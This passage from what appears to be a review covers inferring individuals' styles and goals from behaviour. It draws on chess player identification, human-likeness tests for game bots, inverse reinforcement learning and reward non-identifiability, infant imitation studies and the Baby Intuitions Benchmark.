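| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%, when the researchers used only blunders, meaning moves that reduced the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10%. A simpler classifier that used only the size of each player's errors was right at most 1.4% of the time. The players therefore differ mainly in which mistakes they make, rather than in how bad those mistakes are.

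A personalised model can identify its player even though it mispredicts almost half of their moves, because it is about five percentage points more accurate on that player than on others. At about 35 moves per game, 100 games contain 3,500 moves, so this advantage gives about 175 more correct predictions. If each prediction were independent, chance would typically change a model's total by only about 30.

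McIlroy-Young and colleagues derived a formal version of this argument. Suppose that each model predicts other players' moves with accuracy p and its own player's moves with accuracy p(1 + ε). Among n players, the right model will make the most correct predictions with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of moves, m, satisfies

m > (24/ε²) [ln n + ln(1/δ)].

About 20,000 moves are enough for a 90% chance of success with 400 players and accuracies of 50% and 55%. The guarantee is conservative, and far fewer moves were enough in the experiments.

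Successful identification shows that the models have learned something distinctive about each player, but not that they have inferred the player's intentions. Nearly all of the 400 players were presumably trying to win, so that shared aim could not have helped to tell them apart. The models identified them by differences in how the players pursued it, including how they failed.

A model can identify a chess player without being able to play chess. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for games by the same player. To identify a player, they averaged the lists from 100 of that player's games and picked the candidate with the closest average. With complete games, this picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 97.9% of the time. A much simpler method that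 used only each player's first five moves was right 92.9% of the time, so a player's openings are almost enough to identify them.

The network was still right 86.0% of the time without the moves before move 15, while the simpler method, given the next five moves, fell to 24.4%. The network had therefore learned more than a list of openings. It did much worse with high-ranked players, identifying 30.8% of them from a pool of 2,157. This may be partly because it had trained only on amateurs.

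Omi and colleagues identified each player by fitting a new vector to 100 of their games and finding the most similar stored vector. This was right 94.4% of the time among 47,864 chess players and 86.7% of the time among 2,000 players of Rocket League, a football game played with cars. Identifying one person among so many is difficult, but it does not test whether the agent has learned that person's goal.

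### Human judges

In games research, *believability* often means the illusion that a person is controlling a character. *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (Tencé, Buche and colleagues, 2010) discusses several choices in designing a test of it. Judges who play against a character can test its reactions, while spectators can notice more detail. Including characters controlled by real people provides a reference, because people do not usually get perfect scores either. Judges can rate each character separately or say which of two seems more human.

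In the BotPrize, a competition that began in 2008, the judges were also players. People and computer-controlled bots fought one another in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004, and each had a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. To win the grand prize, a bot had to be tagged as human more than half the time. Two bots did so in 2012, MirrorBot with 52.2% and UT^2 with 51.9%, while the next best scored 36.0%. The human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012).

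The winning margins were very small. *BotPrize 2012 Champion* (Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen) reports that MirrorBot's score came from 23 judgements and UT^2's from 27. These scores correspond to 12 and 14 human tags, so one fewer would have put either bot below half. A score above the human average is also hard to interpret as closeness to human behaviour, because it may mean that the bots displayed more of what the judges expected from a person than the people did.

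The winners' designs show how a bot can achieve this without sharing a person's reasons. *MirrorBot* describes a bot that mirrored other players' behaviour. UT^2 sometimes navigated by replaying recorded human paths, and its designers made its aim less accurate when it moved quickly or shot from far away. They also made it imitate grudges. Jacob Schrum, one of the designers, told UT Austin News that people chase particular enemies even when it is not in their interests, and that "We can mimic that behavior." A rule for choosing whom to chase is enough to produce this pursuit, though an opponent might reasonably infer that the bot wanted revenge. Tencé and colleagues note that people tend to see complex thinking where there is none, as long as nothing destroys the illusion.

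*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) showed 60 people pairs of videos of a character crossing a video game map to reach a marked location. Each person judged ten pairs, six of which contained a human player and an agent. Half of the judges saw a "symbolic" agent, which received only simple measurements such as the direction and distance of the target. These judges correctly picked the human 77% of the time. The others saw a "hybrid" agent, which also received a coarse image of its surroundings, and correctly picked the human 84% of the time.

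Both agents were rewarded partly for reaching the target and had learned to reach it reliably. They had the right goal for the task but still did not look human. Human judges can therefore mistakenly accept an agent that lacks the person's goal or reject one that has it.

Devlin and colleagues also trained classifiers to replace the judges. The best distinguished human from agent behaviour 85% of the time, but none reliably reproduced people's judgements about which of two agents looked more human. The researchers advise against rewarding agents for scoring well on such a classifier, because the agents could learn to exploit its weaknesses.

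Guo and colleagues asked 19 people to choose between a video of a human demonstration and one of an agent. Their best agent fooled the judges 39% of the time, where 50% would mean the judges could not tell the difference. Behavioural cloning and RLPD each fooled them 24% of the time, although cloning completed only 11% of the tasks on average and RLPD 68%. The judges evidently gave little weight to whether the agent completed the tasks.

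Even an agent that always passed as human might not resemble any particular person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) argues that when a language model passes as human in short conversations with strangers, this shows only a generic human likeness. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a chess model's play passed as human in most trials, but this too shows only a generic likeness. Testing for likeness to one person requires judges who know that person's play or a comparison with that person's records.

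### Controls

A score for copying a person means little without a population baseline, which is the score of a model given no information about the individual. Omi and colleagues' chess model averaged 59.0% accuracy with personal vectors, while their general model averaged 54.4%. In Rocket League, the figures were 56.1% and 53.1%. A random guess in Rocket League would be right only 0.05% of the time, so comparing the personalised model with chance would greatly exaggerate how much it had learned about each player. Comparing it with a model of somebody else tests whether the gain is specific to that person.

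The person's own consistency is another reference point, because no copy can be expected to resemble someone more closely than they resemble themselves. Omi and colleagues divided the records of 50 players into parts and trained a vector on each part. Vectors from the same player were far more similar than vectors from different players. However, the measured consistency depends on how the records are divided. In their stylometry study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided each player's games as White by whether the player opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the two groups were as far apart as the games of different people. A random division hides this variation because each part contains both openings.

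Tests should also include data recorded later than the training data. If researchers divide games at random, games from the same week can end up in both the training and test sets, so a temporary habit may look like a lasting one. For the personalised Maia models, McIlroy-Young and colleagues held out all games from December 2020 and found the same pattern of results as in their random test set. But one month is short, and they had selected players with stable ratings, so the result doesn't show how long a model would remain accurate for someone who was still improving.

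Finally, researchers need to report results separately for situations that never appeared in training. The personalised Maia models were more accurate on positions from their training data than on new ones. They were still more accurate than the population models late in the game, when almost every position was new. But those positions came from the same player's ordinary games, where an agent that has learned only a behavioural proxy can also do well.

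## Inferring goals from actions, and why many goals fit the same actions

A model can closely match a person's behaviour by relying on a behavioural proxy, so some researchers estimate the goal itself and predict behaviour from that. They have to assume something about how people choose actions, because an action is evidence of a goal only if people tend to act in ways that serve their goals. They usually assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Even if that assumption is exactly right and the record of actions is endless, several reward functions can explain the actions equally well.

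### Boltzmann choice

Let Q(s, a) stand for the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. *Boltzmann choice* makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ):

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summing over the available actions b.

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to a perfect planner.

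Under this assumption, mistakes are informative. Rearranging the formula gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

If a woman walks to the shop by the main street on 55% of mornings and by a side street on 45%, then at β = 1 we infer that the main street is worth 0.2 more to her. If she always took the main street, we could tell only that she preferred it, not by how much. The estimate also depends on β, which sets how reliably she chooses the route she values more. At β = 2 the same choices imply a difference of only 0.1, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone has strong preferences or chooses reliably.

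### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used this assumption to model how people work out where someone is going. Their method starts with a list of candidate goals, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

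Suppose the walker is equally likely to be going to the shop or the library. The shop is five minutes away through the park and seven by the road, while the library is eight minutes away through the park and six by the road. If each minute lowers utility by 1 and β is 1, she enters the park with probability 88% when going to the shop and 12% when going to the library. Seeing her enter the park therefore raises the probability that she is going to the shop from 50% to 88%. At β = 0.5 it rises only to 73%, because a less reliable planner is more likely to enter the park by mistake.

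Baker and colleagues compared such calculations with the judgements of 16 people, who watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked goals. The 99 animations stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In two of them, the dot took the same path around a wall, but in one the wall had a gap. Participants rated one of the goals lower when there was a gap, because a dot heading for that goal could have gone through it.

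The model that best matched these ratings allowed the dot's goal to change along the way. A simpler model with one fixed goal could explain a detour only as noise, which meant a low β. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. A model that allows for all three possibilities has more ways to explain her path.

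The experiment is good evidence about how people infer goals, but it cannot show that such inferences about a real person's goals are correct. The researchers drew the paths themselves and told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals.

### Fitting a reward function

Often there is no short list of goals to choose from. *Maximum-entropy IRL* instead searches for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as minutes spent walking or metres of greenery. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a whole route τ is

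P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where f(τ) lists the route's feature totals, θ lists their weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible routes. Training adjusts θ to maximise the average log-probability of the recorded routes. The derivative of θ·f(τ) is f(τ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of f over the routes the model predicts. The gradient is therefore

average features of the recorded routes − average features of the predicted routes.

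Suppose the only feature for the walker who took the park on 90 of 100 mornings is greenery, which is 1 for the park and 0 for the road. With a weight of zero, the model predicts the park on half the mornings, so the gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the weight rises. The weight stops rising at about 2.2, where the model also predicts the park on 90% of mornings.

So training ends when the model's behaviour matches the person's on the chosen features. If we add a second feature, familiarity, which is also 1 for the park and 0 for the road, any two weights that add up to 2.2 fit equally well. We therefore cannot tell from the fit whether she likes greenery or simply repeats a familiar route.

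When actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers use a version in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) compares this with *dynamic discrete choice*, a model from economics in which people always pick the best option, but each option's value includes a random element that researchers cannot see. With suitable scales, the two models predict exactly the same behaviour. A walker who varies her route at random could therefore leave the same record as one who always has a good reason that researchers cannot see, such as a letter to post.

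*Adversarial IRL* estimates a reward by training two networks against each other. A classifier learns to tell the person's steps from an agent's, while the agent learns to take steps that the classifier attributes to the person. The classifier gives each step a score, f, and estimates the probability that it came from the person as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the agent's policy. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than chance, so exp(f) must equal π(a|s), which by then matches the person's policy. As Kang points out, f is then only the logarithm of the probability that the person would choose that step. To obtain a reward, the method then splits f into a reward and a correction that depends on where each step starts and ends.

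### Recognising a goal from someone's habits

A planner that treats every departure from the best route as random noise will misjudge the goals of people with regular habits. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) give the example of someone whose grocery shop is north-east of home and whose workplace is south-east. The walk to the shop takes equally long whether they go north or east first, but this person always goes north first, through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work. A model that assumes people walk efficiently would assign about equal probability to both destinations.

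GRAIL learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from recordings of the person pursuing it. Given the start of a new journey, it compares the person's actions with each policy's predictions and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. The policies can come from behavioural cloning or adversarial methods, including adversarial IRL. GRAIL uses only the policy, even when the method also produces a reward.

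Elhadad and colleagues reproduced the park example in a small grid world with two goals. After seeing the first 20–40% of a route, all versions of GRAIL identified the goal with a perfect F1 score of 1. F1 combines the share of goals a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. A system that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about the same as guessing. In another test, with six goals and pointless turns added to every route, the cloning version scored 0.84 after seeing 30% of a route, compared with 0.57 for the trial-and-error system. When the routes were efficient, the trial-and-error system scored 0.87 and the cloning version 0.79.

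The habitual routes favoured GRAIL because it had trained on examples of them, while the method it was compared with had no examples of the person's movements. The experiments show that knowing someone's habits is useful, but the habits were synthetic and the environment never changed. GRAIL also needs a complete list of possible goals and recordings labelled with the right one, so it can recognise only goals that someone has already listed.

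Elhadad and colleagues treat the preference for the park as a bias in how the person reaches the shop. A researcher fitting a reward function could equally well count the park as something the person wants, since both descriptions predict the same walk.

### Rewards that cancel along the way

Some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour at all. *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, with zero for any state where the task ends, and changes the reward to

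R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every path from the same starting point therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the person does, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Putting this into the Boltzmann formula gives

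π′(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a) − βΦ(s)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b) − βΦ(s)) = π(a|s),

because the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) appears in every term and cancels. Kang proves the same result for the maximum-entropy planner.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 at the park gate and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function adds 4.5 for arriving at the gate and subtracts 5 for leaving it. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so it is discounted to 4.5 and the two cancel. Taken literally, the new reward function describes someone who loves arriving at the park and hates leaving it, but it predicts exactly the same walks as the original.

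Shaping can even produce a reward that no longer singles out the destination. If Φ(s) is the value function, the best action in each state has an average reward of 0 and every other action has a negative average reward. A walker who wants to reach the shop and a walker who cares only about taking the right next step would make the same choices. This helps explain the smoothly rising reward that MacGlashan and Littman's learner found at a horizon of six steps.

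Adversarial IRL is designed to separate the reward from the shaping terms, which go into a correction term. Kang shows that this works only under four conditions: the reward depends on the state alone, each action always has the same outcome in a given state, the possible moves connect the states in a suitable way and the data cover them, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

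### Rewards that average out

When an action's outcome is uncertain, its reward can also change without affecting a person's choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a *redistribution* of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average reward the same. The person has to choose before knowing the outcome, so the choice depends only on the average.

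Suppose the walker's side street leads to the park or to a busy road with equal probability, perhaps because a gate is sometimes locked. The main street is worth 1.2 to her. One reward function gives 2 for the park and 0 for the road, and another gives 0 for the park and 2 for the road. Under either one, the side street is worth 1 on average. At β = 1, the probability that she takes it is

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(1.2)) = 45%.

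One function describes a woman who likes the park and the other a woman who would rather walk beside traffic, yet no number of mornings can distinguish them. If the council then unlocked the gate for good, so that the side street always led to the park, the predictions would separate:

| Reward for park | Reward for road | Takes the side street when the outcome is uncertain | Takes the side street when it always leads to the park |
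|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 45% | 69% |
| 0 | 2 | 45% | 23% |

A researcher could avoid the ambiguity by giving the side street a single score, wherever it leads. That score would be 1, which is enough to predict her choices while the gate is unreliable but not to tell whether she likes the park.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known environment, discount factor and β, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when some combination of shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The same is true of the maximum-entropy planner. If the planner is assumed to be perfect, more reward functions fit its actions, because perfect choices do not show how much worse the rejected actions were.

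### Using an inferred reward somewhere else

This ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same and the assumption about the planner is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under these conditions all the reward functions compatible with a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy policy rank all policies in the same order. An assistant planning the walker's route through the same streets, with the same unreliable gate, could use any of these reward functions.

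The guarantee disappears once the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions' outcome probabilities change, reward functions that fit the old data perfectly can give those actions any average reward. Even a tiny change can be enough. Suppose the side street now leads to the park 51% of the time instead of 50%. A reward of 101 for the park and −99 for the road also averages 1 under the old probabilities, but it averages 3 under the new ones, and the predicted share of mornings on the side street rises to 86%. Swapping the two rewards gives an average of −1 and a prediction of 10%.

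A small change in the discount factor can do similar damage, because the shaping terms no longer cancel. In the park-gate example, a planner with a discount factor of 0.8 still receives 4.5 for arriving at the gate but counts the penalty for leaving as only 4, so it gains 0.5 by passing through. Multiplying Φ by a hundred raises that gain to 50, which could make a long detour worthwhile, although the larger Φ would have no effect at the original discount factor.

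These worst cases depend on extreme reward values. If the rewards for the park and the road had to lie between 0 and 2, changing the probability from 50% to 51% would leave the two opposite predictions about one percentage point apart. Prior knowledge about what people could plausibly want can therefore limit the errors that small changes cause. It helps much less when the side street starts leading to the park every time, because both functions in the table are plausible.

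### Assuming the wrong planner

Real people do not follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, so researchers also need to know how wrong an assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked this out for the three standard planners, using two criteria for success. The easier one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the harder one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

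| Assumed planner | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann planner tolerates random slips fairly well by the easier standard. A person can be much less consistent than the formula predicts, and err in a different pattern, as long as the best action remains the most common.

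Persistent mistakes are more serious. A walker who doesn't know about a faster side street never takes it, and a chess player with a blind spot may choose a blunder more often than the right move. In both cases the most common action is not the best one, so the guarantee does not apply. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann choice will then mistake ignorance or oversight for preference.

The walker's case also involves an error about the environment, because the researcher calculates the walker's Q values from a complete map, but the walker planned with an incomplete one. If the researcher has the wrong outcome probabilities or discount factor, none of the standard planners guarantees that the inferred reward will identify the best policies correctly. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper proves that even a small error of this kind can have a large effect, contrary to what they expected in 2023. It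 measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 is the distance between a function and its exact opposite. However small the error in the outcome probabilities or discount factor, it is impossible to guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a slight change in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses people who are almost indifferent between all their options, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the preferences that a researcher infers. This makes the result less worrying, and Skalse and Abate note that researchers could exclude such cases by setting a minimum size for the reward function.

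### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the planner and the reward cannot both be learned from the data without further assumptions, because many different pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Suppose the walker always goes through the park. Each row below explains her walks perfectly.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| A reward for reaching the shop quickly | Plans well, but with a map that lacks the side street |
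| 1 for doing whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Rational: picks the action with the most reward |
| −1 for doing whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Anti-rational: picks the action with the least reward |
| 0 for everything | Goal-less: follows her usual policy whatever the reward |

The choice of pair determines how a machine meant to help her will act. With the first pair, it would tell her about the side street. With the rational pair, it would keep her walking through the park, and with the anti-rational pair, it would stop her from doing anything she normally does. With the goal-less pair, it would have no reason to do anything.

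Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to rule out the bottom three rows, which most people would dismiss as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this by measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any program that describes her policy needs only a few more lines to describe the rational, anti-rational or goal-less pair. For any pair that fits her actions, applying the planner to the reward produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any that fit.

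The plausible pair must contain extra information, because it specifies which parts of her behaviour come from her goal and which from her faulty map. A preference for simplicity is therefore more likely to count against it than for it. Simplicity also cannot determine the sign of a reward function. For any planner and reward, a few lines of code can reverse the reward's sign and make the planner reverse it back, leaving behaviour unchanged.

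Observing someone in several environments can reduce the ambiguity from shaping and redistribution, but it does not rule out a rational planner whose reward is for doing whatever the person does in each environment. Skalse and Abate note that the result concerns algorithms that learn the planner and the reward at the same time, from a single stream of behaviour. It leaves open learning about the planner from some other source.

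### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the missing information has to come from *normative assumptions*, which specify what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. Observations of behaviour alone cannot establish these assumptions. One could assume, for example, that people who sincerely regret a choice have usually made a mistake. If the walker is annoyed to learn about the side street, that assumption favours the faulty map over a love of parks as the explanation. Without the assumption, a researcher could explain her annoyance with another contrived reward, because it is also behaviour.

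People seem to make assumptions like this from an early age. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of six to twelve months watched a shape move efficiently towards a goal. When the surroundings changed, the infants expected the shape to take the most efficient new path to the same goal. Assuming that people act efficiently rules out the anti-rational and goal-less planners, but not a rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person does. Ruling out that planner requires a further assumption about the kinds of things people want.

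Economists often deal with potential shaping by fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance. Kang's example is a model of bus maintenance in which the researcher specifies the cost of replacing an engine. If the planner, environment and discount factor are also known, the person's choices determine all the other rewards. Kang calls fixing the reward a normalisation because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. But the inferred rewards still depend on what the researcher fixed. If the researcher fixed the reward for standing still at zero everywhere, and the walker loved to stand in the park, the model would predict her walks correctly but be wrong about what she enjoys.

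Another response is to build known human weaknesses into the planner, as Evans and colleagues did with ignorance and temptation. Researchers can also estimate how many steps ahead a person plans. Skalse and Abate point to similar work on people who avoid risk, and to an empirical study by Chan, Critch and Dragan. The study found that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the planner becomes more accurate, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Skalse and Abate still doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of human planning, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

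### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most of these methods assume the person's policy is fixed, but people often improve while being recorded. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommendation system whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An algorithm that treated every early choice as a considered preference would misjudge this user. The paper examines what an observer can infer from the user's actions without seeing how much the user enjoyed each film.

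They considered two kinds of learner. One, a *no-regret learner*, may start badly, but the average reward it loses by not always taking the best action falls towards zero. An observer can identify this learner's best action by predicting whatever the learner did last time. When there is only one situation to act in, the observer's total loss is at most one unit more than the learner's. With several situations, the observer predicts the learner's last action in each, and the extra loss is at most one unit per situation.

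The observer cannot learn how good the options the user rarely chooses are. Two users might both settle on thrillers when one likes comedies almost as much and the other can't stand them. If neither goes back to comedies often enough, their records will look the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating the full set of rewards, there is a no-regret learner for which the average error never disappears.

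Their *Boltzmann learner* keeps choosing every option with a probability that depends on its estimated reward, while those estimates approach the truth. Such a user would still watch an occasional comedy, and how often they did so would show how much they liked comedies. If β is known and the rewards have a fixed total, the observer can estimate the rewards by counting choices and applying the Boltzmann formula in reverse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works when there is only one situation. With several situations, their guarantee covers the Q values, and Skalse and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of Q leaves the redistribution of rewards unresolved.

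Both results depend on the person eventually learning what is best. The London commuters who found a better route only because of a strike had stopped learning too early, so neither model would have suited their earlier travel records.

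## Tests that use failed, constrained or indirect actions

When a person succeeds, an observer who copies the action and one who has inferred the goal will often do the same thing, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Unwilling or unable?* (2023), a study of how dogs react to people, explains that researchers get around this by staging actions that fail or are constrained by circumstances. The person's action then differs from their apparent goal, so an observer who copies the action should respond differently from one who has inferred the goal.

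### Failed attempts

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five toys built for the experiment. One was a dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard. Some children watched an adult pull it apart. Others watched him try three times, but each time his hand slipped off one end, so they never saw it come apart. He failed in similar ways with the other toys, for example by repeatedly dropping a string of beads just outside a cup. The adult did not show disappointment or say what he was trying to do. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

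| What the ten children in each group saw | Trials in which they performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| The completed act | 38 of 50 |
| Three failed attempts | 40 of 50 |
| The adult handling the toy in other ways | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

The children who saw only failures performed the intended act about as often as those who saw it completed, without a long period of trial and error. Children of this age also copy arbitrary movements. Nine of the ten who saw the adult handle the toys in other ways repeated at least one of his movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.

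In a second experiment, 30 children saw a person's hands slip off the dumbbell and another 30 saw mechanical pincers make the same movements. Eighteen children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the person, but only three did after watching the machine. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age interpret people's movements, but not those of objects, in terms of goals.

However, the toys may have suggested what to do. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, repeated the test with copies of the toys and added two conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult's actions, so infants saw each toy only before and after the act. In the other, the adult held the relevant parts close together, such as the beads just above the cup, without trying anything further. The table shows how often infants performed the intended act.

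| What the infants saw | First experiment, 19 months | Second experiment, 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 44% |
| The toy before and after | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | – | 48% |
| The adult handling the toy in other ways | 25% | – |

Infants did about as well after seeing the parts close together as after seeing someone try and fail. They may therefore have worked out what the toys could do, rather than what the adult wanted. They rarely copied the failed actions, which made up 6% of first actions in the failed-attempt groups.

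With only ten infants in each group, these experiments could easily have missed a real difference between the conditions. The toys alone also do not easily explain the result with Meltzoff's pincers, which moved the same dumbbell in much the same way as the hands did, but that comparison used only one toy. Together, the results support some sensitivity to goals at 18 months, though performing the intended act does not prove it in any one child.

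### Constrained actions

In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-old infants an action that succeeded by an unusual method. A woman switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Thirteen infants could see that her hands were free. For the other 14, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, nine of the 13 who had seen her hands free used their own foreheads, compared with three of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied.

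A simple copier would use its forehead equally often in both conditions. The researchers argued that the infants had considered the woman's reasons. If she used her head when her hands were free, doing so might have some advantage. If her hands were busy, she had no choice, and the infants had no need to copy her because their own hands were free.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar difference, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head movement when the hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were not. But they suspected that the sight of the woman wrapped in a blanket had distracted infants from her head movement, so they had another group play with her for five minutes while she was already wrapped. In this group, 11 of 15 copied the head movement, which is the opposite of what the original explanation predicts,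 because these infants had more time to notice that she could not use her hands.

The researchers also tried distracting infants with red smiley faces while the woman's hands were free. Eight of 15 copied her, a rate not reliably different from that in either original condition. The evidence that familiarity removes the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that distraction produces it.

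Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference in imitation between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children. About half of the children in one study and 42% in the other copied the adult's head movement from memory. However, the adult did not pretend to be cold, so the children may have had less reason to think that her hands were unavailable. The paper also describes a proposal by Paulus and colleagues that infants copy more readily when an adult's posture matches their own. Infants steady themselves with their hands on the table as they lean forward, as the woman did when her hands were free. Beisert and colleagues reply that this cannot explain their familiarised group, who copied the woman without any such match.

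The blanket changed both what the woman could do and how the scene looked. A similar test for a machine would need a control scene that looks just as unusual but leaves the demonstrator free to act normally.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy actions that plainly do not help achieve the goal, which is called *over-imitation*. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) traces the finding to Horner and Whiten, who showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied steps that had no visible effect on the reward. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop steps they identify as irrelevant. If copying a needless step meant that an observer had missed the goal, these apes would seem to understand goals better than the children.

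Children may over-imitate because they mistakenly think the extra steps are necessary, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) calls causal confusion, but this is probably not the only reason. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects that required little causal reasoning, and found that over-imitation increased with age. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), most children and adults at a zoo copied unnecessary steps from someone they thought was another visitor, without knowing that they were in an experiment.

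*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) discusses the idea that faithful copying helps people learn customs and rituals, whose purpose is often not visible. Someone who clinks glasses before drinking may know that the clink does not help them drink, but may want to do things the way other people do. In that case, the extra step is part of their goal.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

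Infants tend to look longer at unexpected events, so researchers can test what infants expect without asking them to copy anything. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts this method for machines. Each trial shows simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. In the test of preferences, eight introductory videos show a shape going to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In one ending, the shape goes to the same object in its new location. In the other, it goes to the old location, which now holds the other object. The path to the old location looks more familiar, but only the path to the new one fits a preference for the object.

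The models learn to predict either the shape's next action or the next frame of the video. The researchers supplied 28,000 background episodes for training, all with expected endings. A model's surprise at an ending is its largest prediction error at any step. The model is correct if its surprise is higher for the ending that does not fit the goal, so guessing would score 50%.

They tested two versions of behavioural cloning and a model that predicted video. The video model and one of the cloning models used a *recurrent network*, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The other cloning model used a simpler network.

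| What the test requires the model to expect | Cloning, simple network | Cloning, recurrent network | Video prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape prefers an object, not a place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| The shape takes an efficient path | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| A shape that took needless detours before may do so again | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| The shape fetches a key only when a barrier blocks its way | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

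The simpler network's score of 26.3% is more informative than a score near 50%, which would be chance. The network was wrong so often because it had learned where the shape usually went instead of which object it went to, and location was a proxy for the object in the recorded journeys. The two recurrent models used distance as a proxy instead, predicting in about 70% of trials that the shape would go to the nearer object.

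The near-perfect scores for efficient paths could also be misleading. A model that always predicts the shortest route will pass that test, but it will also predict the shortest route for a shape that has always taken detours. The recurrent models behaved roughly this way, which a single average over all the tests would have hidden.

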